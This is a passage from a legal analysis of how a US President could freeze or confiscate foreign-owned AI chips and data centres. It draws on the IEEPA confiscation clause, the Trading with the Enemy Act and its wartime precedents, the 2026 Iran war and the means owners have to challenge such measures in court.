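The war with Iran, which the United States attacked on 28 February 2026, gave Trump a much better chance to use the confiscation clause than any President had had since 2003. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, wrote that the attack strained even the executive branch's own generous view of the President's war powers. But the clause requires only that the country be engaged in hostilities, whether or not the President was entitled to start them. Trump also had a declared emergency in force, because on 2 March he renewed the one that has underpinned sanctions on Iran since 1995 (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency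 With Respect to Iran*, 2026).

The government would also have struggled to deny that hostilities existed. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that American forces blockaded Iran on 13 April and three days later claimed the right to stop and search all Iranian vessels, a belligerent right that exists only in an armed conflict.

In June, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told his staff to work out how the government could lawfully take Iranian assets and pay Gulf countries for their war damage with the proceeds. A source told CBS News that the department would do so (*Treasury Department plans to use Iranian assets to help U.S. Gulf allies*). On 11 June Bessent wrote, in a post reprinted by Townhall, that "funds extracted from Iranian Accounts" would pay for damage to Gulf allies. RANE thought the announcement was probably meant to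 push Iran towards negotiations. On 17 June the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum, which the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) describes as intended to end hostilities permanently.

*Iran War Day 147* (Berger, 2026) reported that the United States and Iran were trading strikes again by late July. On 23 July Trump announced on Truth Social that from then on, damage to ships and cargo would be paid for with "Iranian Money that the United States has in its possession, and controls". He did not specify which incidents would qualify, according to Xinhua's *Trump says future maritime damages will be paid by U.S.-controlled Iranian assets* (2026). Iran's foreign minister condemned the statement the same day.

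Trump's statement confuses freezing property with owning it. *Vesting of Iranian Assets*, a 1980 Justice Department opinion, explained that Jimmy Carter's blocking order over the hostage crisis did not let the United States use Iran's property and did not change who owned it. IEEPA then gave no power to vest property, so Carter couldn't have taken title by signing another order. Trump could have, but his social media post is not a vesting order. It doesn't identify any accounts, name an agency to receive title, or make a finding about Iran's part in the hostilities.

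Bessent's remarks about cryptocurrency were just as loose. He told Fox Business, in *Scott Bessent says US seized roughly $1B in Iranian crypto*, that the government had "outright grabbed the wallets". Yet Fox Business' *Treasury freezes $344M in crypto* describes Iran-linked cryptocurrency as frozen. "Seized" could mean that a company froze the tokens at the Treasury's request, that agents took control under a court warrant, or that the government became the owner. The original owner keeps title in the first two cases, so an owner of AI chips would need to know which meaning an official intended.

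By August the fighting had given way to what Axios' *Bessent unveils sanctions designed to cripple Iran* (2026) called a "no war, no deal" limbo, which made it less certain that the United States "is engaged in armed hostilities." But the blockade was still in force, and using warships to close a country's ports is a fairly strong argument that hostilities continue. That month Del Valle (2026), in *What Bessent's economic isolation of Iran could look like*, listed confiscation on the Iraqi model among the administration's options. She added that the United States may be able to reach few Iranian state assets, since much of the country's overseas wealth is in third countries whose governments would have to cooperate.

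Trump appears not to have used the clause by early December. Official accounts of the campaign describe sanctions. In November the U.S. Treasury Department announced measures against more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and their staff (*Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*). On 2 December the department counted another 185 entities, 66 individuals and 31 vessels under sanctions, for a total of 1,700 since February 2025 (Shalal 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). A confiscation would be hard to keep secret, because the President must report to Congress immediately whenever he uses IEEPA powers.

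One reason for holding back may be that frozen money is useful in a negotiation only while the government can still give it back. The same would be true of chips for a year or two. But if the Revolutionary Guard had owned the Virginia hall through shell companies, Trump could have taken its shares at almost any point that spring, with a stronger legal basis than in any other situation since 2003.

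### Venezuela

The United States has dealt with Venezuelan state money mostly by choosing whom to recognise as Venezuela's government. Obama froze some of the government's assets in 2015. When Trump recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in January 2019, he let Guaidó use Venezuelan government accounts at the Federal Reserve and American banks, as Casey and colleagues describe. Since Washington regarded Guaidó's government as the rightful owner, it didn't need to take title to the money.

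In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military support, which would have made it awkward to base an order on armed hostilities. Days later Trump signed an order on Venezuelan oil revenue held in US Treasury accounts. The order relied on a new IEEPA emergency to protect the money from creditors, and treated it as Venezuela's sovereign property in American custody. Washington could therefore control how the money was spent without confiscating it.

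A government could try something similar with chips by holding them "for" a foreign owner while deciding how to use them. That would be harder to defend if the owner were a private company, because the President's power to recognise new governments doesn't extend to company boards.

### Russian state assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, of which only about $5 billion was in the United States. Many people wanted to give the money to Ukraine. The confiscation clause didn't fit, because American forces were not fighting Russia and Biden wanted to keep them out of the war. Using the clause to take the $5 billion would have meant declaring that the United States was engaged in armed hostilities with a nuclear power.

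Tribe thought Biden didn't need the confiscation clause that Congress added in 2001. His main argument was that the ordinary freezing power already lets the President "direct and compel" the "transfer" of foreign property, and that the Supreme Court had enforced those words in the Iranian hostage case. Stephan replied that Congress would have had no reason to add the clause if the freezing power already allowed such transfers. Tribe answered that Congress often repeats itself to be safe, and that a later law doesn't narrow an earlier power merely by implication.

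Stephan has the stronger argument, particularly since the tariff ruling. In 1977 the House committee wrote that IEEPA did not include the power to vest property, and Tribe's reading would make the confiscation clause the kind of "wasted ink" that Roberts objected to in *Learning Resources*. The hostage case is also weak support for Tribe's reading, because Iran had agreed to that transfer.

Even if Tribe is right about money, his argument doesn't help a President who wants to take AI chips, because chips are physical assets. He distinguished dollars, which are interchangeable and created by the government, from "land and tangible, physical assets". He wrote that transferring title to the latter is a separate and more complex legal process, and suggested that Congress wanted to clarify that process in 2001.

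Biden's Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said in May 2022 that seizing Russia's reserves would not be legal under existing law. Congress changed the law in April 2024 with the REPO Act (the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians Act). It lets the President confiscate Russian state assets even when the United States is not involved in hostilities, if he first certifies certain things to Congress, including that he has coordinated with the other G7 countries. Biden left office without using the power, which expires after five years.

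The act would be of little use against AI hardware. It covers the property of the Russian state and its agencies, but not a private Russian company's servers. If a Russian ministry owned a cluster in the United States and the President confiscated it, the act would require the President to sell it, as with any confiscated property other than money, and put the proceeds into a fund for Ukraine. The buyer would presumably put the machines back into use. The act does show that Congress can authorize confiscation outside war, though in this case Congress took more than two years to do so.

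The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026 probably doesn't add another power to take title. Trump signed an order to implement it in October (White House 2026). Graham's original bill, from April 2025, dealt only with Russia. It relied on freezes, visa bans and tariffs of at least 500 percent, and included no power to take title. Congress later extended it to Iran, and the measures the Treasury has announced against Iran since October are still sanctions.

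## Taking enemy property under the Trading with the Enemy Act

The Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) lets the President take any foreigner's property in the United States without finding that the owner helped anyone fight. The Shenzhen games studio could lose its 500 servers in Oregon under TWEA simply for being Chinese, though it would probably keep them under IEEPA's confiscation clause. The power exists only "during the time of war", and Congress last declared war in 1942, so nearly everything known about how it works comes from the two world wars.

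### Who counts as an enemy

The 1917 act defines an enemy mainly by where people live and do business. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023), anyone living in a country with which the United States is at war is an enemy, regardless of nationality. The definition also covers anyone outside the United States who does business in that country, any foreign company that does business there, and the enemy government and its agencies. Citizenship matters only if the President issues a proclamation adding the enemy country's citizens who live elsewhere.

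In a declared war with China, an American engineer living in Shanghai would be an enemy under the Act, but a Chinese engineer living in California would not be unless a proclamation covered her. A Korean company with a sales office in Shenzhen would be an enemy even if South Korea were fighting on the American side, but the President could give it a licence.

In the 1920s judges applied this definition literally. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a Swiss insurer was an enemy because it had done business in Germany, and that leaving Germany after the seizure didn't entitle it to its property. *Behn, Meyer & Co. v. Miller* concerned a trading company in the Philippines whose assets the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy property, had seized in February 1918. According to the Court, German subjects held most of the company's shares, but it was chartered in a British colony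 and had never done business in enemy territory. It was therefore not an enemy and could sue to recover its property.

Even if the President takes no enemy property, TWEA forbids anyone in the United States to trade knowingly with an enemy without a licence, and "trade" includes performing any contract. Suppose an American company owned the Virginia hall and rented 4,000 of its chips to a lab in Shenzhen. If Congress declared war on China, the company would have to cut off the lab immediately, even if OFAC had designated no one.

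### Seizing first and hearing the owner later

During the First World War, American companies had to report any property they held for an enemy and any of their own shares that an enemy owned. The Custodian's staff investigated, and if they concluded that an enemy owned the property, the Custodian demanded it. The holder then had to hand it over or, for shares, register them in the Custodian's name. By February 1919 the Custodian had received 35,400 reports and created more than 32,000 trusts, worth over $500 million in total, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2009).

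The Custodian could then manage the property or sell it. At first the law let him sell only to prevent waste, but in March 1918 Congress gave him the powers of an absolute owner. He had to sell to American citizens at public auction unless the President gave reasons for doing otherwise. A claimant who wasn't an enemy could sue under section 9 of the act to get the property back, and the Custodian had to keep it until the case ended.

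The case that tested this order of events concerned 14,900 shares, worth about $5 million, in the Botany Worsted Mills, a New Jersey textile company. A German company owned by the Stoehr family held them through two of the Stoehr sons, who ran the mills. On 20 February 1917, two and a half weeks after the United States broke off relations with Germany, the family transferred the shares to a new New York corporation that it controlled. The New York corporation paid $5,000 up front, only by entries in the books, and owed the rest in instalments it had no realistic means of paying. The German company kept the share certificates.

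The family's scheme began to fail when the mills themselves reported to the Custodian that they had "reason to believe" a German company had an interest in the shares. The Custodian seized the shares in April 1918. One of the sons, an American citizen, sued, arguing that the government couldn't take property from an American corporation without a court hearing first. In *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that in wartime Congress may let officials seize property they believe to be enemy-owned, if the law gives the owner an adequate way to recover it when the officials are wrong. The Court considered a section 9 suit adequate because the judge would decide who owned the property without deferring to the Custodian.

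The procedure would work quickly on AI chips. An official could take control of the Virginia hall on the day he concluded that an enemy owned it, and the Delaware company's lawyers would contest the seizure afterwards. Unlike a share certificate, a cluster of GPUs may lose half its value while a court decides who owns it.

### The German chemical patents

Before the First World War the United States imported most of its dyes and many of its medicines from Germany, and German firms held thousands of American patents on how to make them. The factories and raw materials used to make these products could also produce explosives and poison gas. A. Mitchell Palmer, the Custodian, wanted to use the seized patents to build an American industry.

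In December 1918 Palmer made his first large sale, auctioning the American business of Bayer, the German drug and dye maker, together with about 1,200 patents. According to the Third Circuit's decision in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925), he then realised that the buyer had acquired a private monopoly and might sell the patents back to the Germans after the war. So he had his staff set up a buyer, the Chemical Foundation, a Delaware corporation that had to license its patents to qualified American manufacturers on equal terms and capped its dividends at 6 percent.

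The Foundation paid the government $271,850, or about $44 for each of the 4,764 patents, 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights it held by 1921. Francis Garvan had an obvious conflict of interest. He succeeded Palmer as Custodian in March 1919, became the Foundation's president in the same week, and signed the patents over to it himself.

Warren Harding's administration sued in 1922 to undo the patent sale and lost in all three courts. In 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the price was far below what the patents were worth, and still upheld the sale. The Court reasoned that Congress could take enemy property "without any compensation to the owners", so it could also let the President sell it cheaply. It helped the buyer that the German owners had no claim to a fair price and that only the government, which had sold the patents, was challenging the sale.

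Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into several thousand narrow fields and compared the 335 in which an American firm had licensed a seized patent with the rest. In the licensed fields, American inventors took out roughly 20 percent more patents a year between 1919 and 1939. Firms might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway, but the result held up when Moser and Voena counted the patents available for licensing instead of those that firms chose. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no such gain.

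Most of the gain from the seized German patents took eight or nine years to arrive. The German companies had left essential details out, and in 1923 a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug by following one of the patents. A government that took 12,000 H100s would face a much shorter delay because American engineers already know how to run them. The new operator would mainly need to erase the disks and replace the passwords.

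### General Aniline and Film

I.G. Farben, the cartel that German chemical companies formed in 1925, learned from these losses and hid its control of its next American businesses. The main one became General Aniline and Film, which made dyes, chemicals and photographic products. On paper, a Swiss holding company called I.G. Chemie, later renamed Interhandel, controlled it.

Farben also used Americans to hold shares in General Dyestuff, which sold its dyes in the United States. The U.S. Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971) describes how Farben kept control of those shares. Each shareholder signed an option that let Farben buy the shares at any time for $100 each plus 6 percent interest. The shareholders also signed their certificates in blank and left them with Farben's lawyers in New York. Farben later transferred the options to an American company that a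 director's brother had set up, and then to another.

An investigator could have spotted both the Stoehr transfer and the Farben options from the price. By 1939 the holder of the options could have bought General Dyestuff stock with a book value of $2.85 million for $600,000, terms that an unrelated buyer would not get. The same test would work on an American company that owned a GPU cluster and had given a foreign group the right to buy it for a fifth of its value.

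The United States declared war on Germany on 11 December 1941, and a week later Congress extended the vesting power to the property of every foreign national. The government took nearly all of General Aniline's shares in two orders, on 16 February and 24 April 1942. According to Time magazine, the company was by far the biggest of the 434 enemy companies the government seized in that war.

Interhandel said that it was a neutral Swiss company and that the shares were its own, and the dispute outlasted the war by two decades. Apart from the sale in the last row, which the U.S. Court of Claims reports, the dates below come from *Settlement of Interhandel Case* (1964):

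| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1942 | The government takes the shares |
| 1948 | Interhandel sues for their return |
| October 1957 | Switzerland sues the United States at the International Court of Justice |
| June 1958 | The Supreme Court reinstates Interhandel's suit, which a lower court had dismissed |
| March 1959 | The International Court rules the Swiss case inadmissible |
| October 1962 | Congress lets the government sell the company before the suit ends |
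| 1964 | The two sides settle |
| March 1965 | The government sells its stock for more than $329 million |

The trial judge had dismissed the suit because Interhandel didn't produce a Swiss bank's records, which Swiss secrecy law barred it from handing over. Investigators tracing the owner of a data hall through a neutral country could run into similar laws. The government never got a final ruling on who had owned General Aniline. Under the settlement, it split the proceeds from the disputed 89 percent of the shares equally with Interhandel and kept everything from the remaining 11 percent. At the sale price, Interhandel's half came to about $146 million, from which it paid the government $23.9 million for taxes and other expenses.

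The General Dyestuff shareholders waited even longer. In 1939 Farben's managers had concluded that the government would seize any company in which they held an interest, even a hidden one, so they gave up their options and relied on the goodwill of friendly Americans. Ernest Halbach, an American who had worked at General Dyestuff since the 1920s, bought enough shares to control it. The government took his stock in 1942, arguing that he was still a front for Farben. In 1971, 29 years after the seizure, the Court of Claims decided that he had really owned the stock. The plaintiffs claimed $22.2 million of the money from the 1965 sale.

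AI chips would lose most of their value in that time. The 1962 law partly solves this problem by adding a general rule to section 9. During a war or national emergency, the President can have disputed property sold and the money held until the court decides. An owner who won would then get the sale price, which would be worth much more than 23-year-old processors. But the owner couldn't force a sale if the President preferred to keep the chips running for the war effort.

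### Owners who weren't enemies

Congress widened the vesting power in 1941 to deal with companies like Interhandel. The old rules treated a company as separate from its shareholders, so a Swiss or Dutch company could recover seized property even if Germans owned every share. The amended section 5(b) covered the property of any foreign national, including nationals of friendly countries.

Congress didn't change section 9, which still let anyone who was "not an enemy" sue for the return of property. In *Clark v. Uebersee Finanz-Korporation* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court had to reconcile the two sections. The government had taken shares in several American businesses from Uebersee, a Swiss company that said no enemy had any interest in it. The government argued that this made no difference, since it could now take any foreign property and had no duty to return it.

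Justice William Douglas rejected that argument. He wrote that Congress had extended the power to reach enemies hiding behind neutral companies, and had shown no wish to keep the property of real neutrals. A foreign owner free of what he called "enemy taint" could therefore sue to get its property back. But he also read "enemy" more broadly than the courts had in the 1920s, so an enemy-controlled company could no longer win by showing that it was chartered in Switzerland.

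Uebersee lost five years later. The U.S. Supreme Court found that an enemy national dominated the company and that his son, who held legal title to the shares, did as his father wished. In 1947 the Court had left open how small an enemy stake would taint a company, and whether a single share would be enough. It answered part of this in 1952, when it held in a case brought by some of Interhandel's shareholders that innocent shareholders in a tainted company could recover their proportionate part of its property.

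*Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark*, decided the same day as the first Uebersee case, concerned two blocks of shares in a Delaware company that the Custodian took in November 1942. A Swiss firm was the registered owner, but the Custodian had found that it held the shares for a German mining company. Swiss banks claimed to hold the certificates as security for loans, so the Custodian told the Delaware company to cancel them and issue new ones in his name. The company feared that the banks would sue it.

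The U.S. Supreme Court told the company to obey the order. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that "war brooks no delay" and held that the government could take any alien's property in the United States at once and compensate friendly owners later. TWEA protected the company from lawsuits for following the order. The ruling also allows the government to take a friendly lender's lien, which the 1917 act had protected.

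If the Virginia hall's parent were Chinese and Congress had declared war on China, the Treasury could order the Delaware company to reissue its shares, wherever the certificates were. The Treasury might not need the shares, because TWEA lets the President define the terms in section 5(b). Franklin Roosevelt's wartime freezing order classed a company as a foreign "national" if foreigners owned or controlled a substantial part of its stock, and under that definition the President could take the servers directly.

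| | IEEPA's confiscation clause | TWEA |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Armed hostilities, or after a foreign attack | A war that Congress has declared |
| Whose property | Foreigners who took part or helped | Any foreigner's, though non-enemies can sue for return |
| Servers owned by a foreign group's Delaware subsidiary | The shares; the servers only if a court disregards the subsidiary | The shares, and probably the servers |
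| When it ends | When the hostilities do, unless the basis is a past attack | At a peace treaty, unless the President proclaims an earlier date |

After the First World War, Congress returned much of the property that the Custodian had taken from Germans. In 1948, after the Second World War, it instead added section 39 to the act, which bars the government from returning German and Japanese property or paying for it. The U.S. Supreme Court read that bar narrowly in *Guessefeldt v. McGrath* (1952). The case concerned a German citizen who had lived in Hawaii for four decades, went to Germany on holiday in 1938 and couldn't get home. The Court held that he had never become a resident of Germany, so he wasn't an enemy and could sue.

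### The factories kept running

In both wars the government took businesses to use them. In 1918 the Custodian's textile mills made army uniforms and his machine shops made artillery. They made so much profit that officials worried about having to return the earnings to the German owners, which was one reason Congress gave him the power to sell. General Aniline stayed in business for 23 years under government control. The government sold its controlling stakes in two Tennessee rayon companies to Beaunit Mills, an American textile firm, for $17.1 million. Time magazine estimated that duplicating the plants would have cost more than three times as much.

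None of these transfers reduced the country's productive capacity, and some increased it. Transferring the chemical patents increased it most, because German firms had used them to keep American competitors out. A government that wanted to reduce the total amount of AI computing would find no precedent in these transfers for taking a working asset to shut it down.

TWEA, like IEEPA's confiscation clause, lets the government do almost anything with the property it takes as long as the United States benefits. A President who believed that large training runs were dangerous could decide that storing the chips in a warehouse was a benefit. But TWEA is available only in a declared war, when the armed forces would want as many processors as they could get. If the United States took the Virginia data hall from a Chinese owner during a war over Taiwan, the Pentagon would be the most likely next user.

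### Whether the power exists today

In 1977, Congress confined section 5(b) to wartime but let Presidents keep using the powers they were already exercising against particular countries if they renewed them each year. George W. Bush ended the use of these powers against North Korea in 2008, and Cuba is now the only country to which they still apply.

The Cuba exception probably doesn't include vesting, which means taking title to property. It preserves powers that the President was "exercising" on 1 July 1977, when the government was freezing Cuban property without taking title to it. A government lawyer could point to *Regan v. Wald* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let President Reagan tighten the Cuban travel rules under the exception because the power he used was in active use in 1977. That reasoning is harder to apply to the power to take title. The question has little practical importance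 for AI chips unless a Cuban state company owns some in the United States.

For every other country, whether the act applies depends on what "time of war" means. Under the act, a war begins at midnight on the day Congress declares war or declares that a state of war exists. Congress has done this against 11 countries in five wars, according to Fortune (2026), most recently against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania in June 1942. It authorised the use of force in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq without declaring war. It neither declared war nor authorised the use of force for this year's war with Iran.

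The Iran war produced an argument about wartime economic powers. In April, a few weeks after the Supreme Court had ruled out tariffs under IEEPA, Trump threatened 50 percent tariffs on goods from any country that supplied Iran with weapons. His chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that IEEPA would work this time because the country was "in a state of conflict" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump May Impose Iran Tariff Using Rejected Law, Aide Says*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, disagreed, saying that IEEPA could support an embargo but not a tariff. Budryk (2026), in *US administration tests waters on use of IEEPA in Iran conflict*, wrote that the lack of a formal declaration of war was likely to complicate matters.

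TWEA would have been a more natural basis than IEEPA for a wartime tariff, since it contains the same words about regulating imports. But the law professors Claussen and Meyer pointed out in *War Tariffs* that it expressly requires a declaration of war by Congress, which presumably explains why Hassett relied on IEEPA instead. This didn't change when fighting resumed in the summer. Trump sent Congress a letter about the new strikes dated 10 July, which gave him another 60 days to act without congressional approval, according to O'Brien, Shane and Satter (2026) in *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*. Neither that letter nor the Senate's 47–53 vote in March against a resolution to restrain him is a declaration by Congress, although his supporters could call the vote a kind of consent.

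A government lawyer trying to use TWEA in an undeclared war would point out that the act defines the beginning and end of a war but not "time of war". In the *Prize Cases* the Supreme Court accepted that a war can exist before Congress says so. In 1968 the top military appeals court held that the undeclared war in Vietnam was a "time of war" for the purpose of prosecuting an absent soldier.

The lawyer could then argue from constitutional history. Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his dissent in the tariff case that Presidents had inherent wartime authority to ban trade with enemy nations long before 1917. Aditya Bamzai, a law professor, had argued in a brief that TWEA put this authority into statute and that IEEPA carried it over. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, opposed his theory in a brief. If Bamzai is right, a President fighting an undeclared war might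 not need Congress to trigger this power. The majority in the tariff case left open what a President could do in wartime.

This argument is much weaker for taking property than for banning trade. Even on trade, Claussen and Meyer reply that early Presidents restricted trade with enemies because Congress had authorised it, usually by declaring war, and that they went back to Congress for embargoes on countries with which the United States wasn't at war. On property, the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. United States* (1814) that the government couldn't confiscate enemy property on American soil without a statute authorising it, even though Congress had declared war. The case concerned 550 tons of British-owned timber that officials had seized in Massachusetts during the War of 1812.

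The military court's broad reading didn't last either. In 1970 it held that the army couldn't try a civilian contractor under a rule for a "time of war", because Congress had never declared war in Vietnam. The history of IEEPA is probably the strongest evidence against the broad reading. In 2001 Congress gave the President power to confiscate property during "armed hostilities", which would have added little if TWEA already covered undeclared wars. Bush used the new clause when he took Iraq's money in 2003. A judge would very likely hold that TWEA requires a declaration of war.

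That makes the power unavailable today, but Congress could make it available quickly by declaring war, as it did on Japan one day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Because the vesting power is already in the Code, a President could sign orders taking enemy-owned data halls on the first day of a declared war. The President could also keep signing them until the war formally ended, which might be long after the fighting stopped. The war Congress declared on Germany in December 1941 didn't formally end until October 1951, more than six years after the surrender.

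## How owners can challenge a freeze or a confiscation

An owner can ask OFAC to lift a freeze, or sue in federal court, but the chips normally stay frozen in the meantime. OFAC doesn't have to hold a hearing and has no deadline for answering, according to *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers* (Boyle 2021), a Brennan Center for Justice report. In April 2023 the State Department sanctioned Anna Maria and Giorgos Vassiliades, the adult children of a Cypriot lawyer whom it accused of serving Russian oligarchs. They asked to be removed from the sanctions list in June 2023, sued in July 2024 because they had received no answer, and got their first ruling in July 2025. On the six-year schedule, the Virginia chips would have lost about $140 million in value over the 27 months between the sanctions and that ruling.

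The owner also has to pay lawyers without using its frozen money. According to *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (N.D. Ohio 2009), OFAC refused for over two years to let the Ohio charity pay its lawyers from its own accounts. OFAC then allowed $7,000 for each of two lawyers at the agency stage and the same again for a trial. The Virginia hall's parent could send money from abroad, but an owner with all its funds in the United States would struggle to pay.

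### Arguing that IEEPA doesn't authorise the order

IEEPA lets the President act only "to deal with" a declared threat, and the Vassiliades children argued that they posed none. The government replied that courts can't review the question because foreign policy belongs to the President. Another judge in the same Washington court had accepted that argument five months earlier, in a case about sanctions on the adult children of people linked to Burma's coup. He thought that deciding the question would require him to judge how well the sanctions worked.

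Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, holding that a judge can decide what a statute means and whether an agency has stayed within it. But the children still lost, because he read "to deal with" as a test of purpose. Under that test, a sanction passes if the government plausibly imposed it to address the threat, even if it doesn't work, is out of proportion, or falls on someone who did nothing wrong. The government met the test by saying that sanctioning the children would stop their father from hiding assets with them and would deter other people.

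This standard would help a President who froze a friendly investor's chips to keep a rival from renting them. But it is looser than the Court of International Trade's reading in the tariff litigation, so the question is unsettled.

Owners have a better chance if they rely on legal limits that don't depend on the President's purpose. The operator of a news site could rely on the exception for information, and an owner caught by an order covering AI servers in general could make the major-questions argument. A company with a few passive foreign shareholders could dispute the foreign interest. This last argument won't work for the Virginia hall. In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft*, Sentelle (2003) rejected a Texas charity's claim that a foreigner must hold a legally enforceable interest, and adopted Easterbrook's reasoning about control and use.

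An owner would probably defeat a confiscation under IEEPA if there had been no hostilities or attack. It would have more trouble disputing a finding that it took part in hostilities or an attack, because courts are much less willing to review findings that a statute leaves to the President.

### Arguing that OFAC got the facts wrong

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can cancel an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The Holy Land Foundation, which called itself the largest Muslim charity in the United States, made this argument after OFAC froze its assets in December 2001 over alleged links to Hamas. The D.C. Circuit held that judges should ask whether OFAC's own file gives a rational basis for the decision, rather than find the facts themselves. The file can include hearsay and intelligence reports. The trial judge had refused to consider exhibits the charity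 filed in court because they weren't in that file.

The best precedent for a chip owner is probably a case that Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, won in 2021. The Pentagon had put Xiaomi on its list of Chinese military companies, which would have stopped Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI and that its founder had received a state award. A judge suspended the listing within two months because this evidence was far too weak to show a military link, and the Pentagon then dropped the listing. The drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai lost challenges to a later version of the list in 2025.

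OFAC would therefore risk losing in court if its only evidence was that the Virginia hall's parent was Chinese and worked on AI. Evidence of a contract to supply the Chinese military would probably be enough. WilmerHale adds that judges are suspicious when an agency treats similar parties differently without explaining why, so the owner might point to a comparable Chinese-owned hall nearby that OFAC had left alone.

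A President can avoid this kind of review by personally naming the owner in the executive order. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the President, and the Vassiliades children could use the Act only because they sued the agencies. A careful drafter would therefore list the Virginia parent in an annex to the order. The owner could still argue that the order violated the statute or the Constitution, but it could not challenge the evidence in detail.

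### Which owners have constitutional rights

The Delaware company has the same due process rights and protection against unreasonable seizures as other American corporations, even though foreigners own all its shares. A foreign company that holds chips in its own name is in a weaker position. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (Graber, 2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted a D.C. Circuit rule that a foreign entity "without property or presence" in the United States has no constitutional rights.

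The D.C. Circuit applied that rule in 2001 to an Iranian opposition group, which qualified for due process because it had an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account. The Shenzhen games studio, with 500 servers in Oregon, should qualify too. It is less clear whether the Fourth Amendment's rule against unreasonable seizures protects the studio. In 1990 the Supreme Court denied Fourth Amendment protection to a Mexican citizen after American agents searched his home in Mexico, stressing his lack of voluntary ties to the United States.

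Foreign governments have the weakest grounds for a challenge. In 2002, in a case against Libya, the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign state isn't a "person" entitled to due process. A company may also lose that protection if its government controls it closely enough.

### Notice, reasons and secret evidence

The government can't deprive someone of property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to answer. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Comm. on Foreign Inv. in the U.S.* (2014) involved an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, an arrangement that closely resembles the ownership of the Virginia hall. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training area, and that September President Obama ordered it to sell them.

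The law behind that order, section 721 of the Defense Production Act, bars courts from reviewing the President's "actions". The D.C. Circuit accepted that it couldn't review his judgment about the threat, but held that it could review the procedure he followed. It ruled that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President decided. The government argued that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that a President might intervene. The court answered that Ralls's property rights were complete under state law once the sale closed, and that a known risk of federal action didn't weaken them.

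OFAC normally gives no notice before a freeze, and courts accept this because a bank customer could move the money first. This reasoning applies less clearly to chips. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed Puerto Rico to seize a yacht without warning because a yacht can sail away, but in 1993 it generally required a hearing before the government seizes a house. Nearly 200 tonnes of servers are harder to move than a yacht but easier to move than a house. A judge would probably still excuse the lack of warning, because an owner with a day's notice could copy its models abroad or finish a training run. Once the freeze is in place, this reason mostly no longer applies, so the government would have trouble justifying moving the chips without notice.

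After a freeze, the owner has a right to know the reasons. OFAC gave Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, no reasons for seven months after freezing its assets in February 2004. It asked only for a copy of a Koran that the charity had handed out, so the charity wrongly guessed that its Korans were the problem. A press release then disclosed one of the three reasons OFAC eventually relied on. The Ninth Circuit held that this lack of notice violated due process. KindHearts, an Ohio charity, sent OFAC 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC later said it had misplaced.

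Some of the evidence against a chip owner would almost certainly be secret. Section 1702(c) of IEEPA allows the government to show classified material to the judge without the owner or its lawyers present. In the Holy Land case, Sentelle held that due process required OFAC to disclose only the unclassified part of its file. Graber went further, holding that OFAC should have considered giving Al Haramain an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. OFAC had objected to the extra work but hadn't claimed that either step would endanger national security. The Charity & Security Network reports that the government decided in June 2012 not to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling stands in the western states, but it doesn't bind a court in Virginia.

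These victories rarely release any property. Al Haramain stayed on the list because the judges concluded that better notice wouldn't have changed the outcome. OFAC can also repair a faulty decision by redoing it. In 2002 it gave Holy Land 31 days to respond, considered the reply and listed the charity again, and Sentelle found that procedure adequate. Ralls never built its wind farms and settled with the government in 2015. A due process claim would mainly help the Virginia company learn the government's case against it.

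### Search and seizure

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant, based on probable cause, before the government seizes property. Trial judges in Washington have held that a freeze isn't a seizure, because the owner keeps title. In KindHearts, Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled the other way. He thought those judges had wrongly applied a test for compensation claims, where keeping title matters, while a seizure needs only a meaningful interference with possession. The Supreme Court had held that keeping a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes was a seizure, and OFAC had kept everything KindHearts owned frozen for more than three years.

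The government replied that no court had required a warrant for an economic freeze in nearly a century. Carr answered that the owners in the earlier Supreme Court cases hadn't raised the Fourth Amendment, probably because most of them were foreign governments or foreigners abroad, whom the amendment doesn't protect. He also rejected the claim that OFAC had no time to go to a judge, since it had investigated the charity before freezing its assets.

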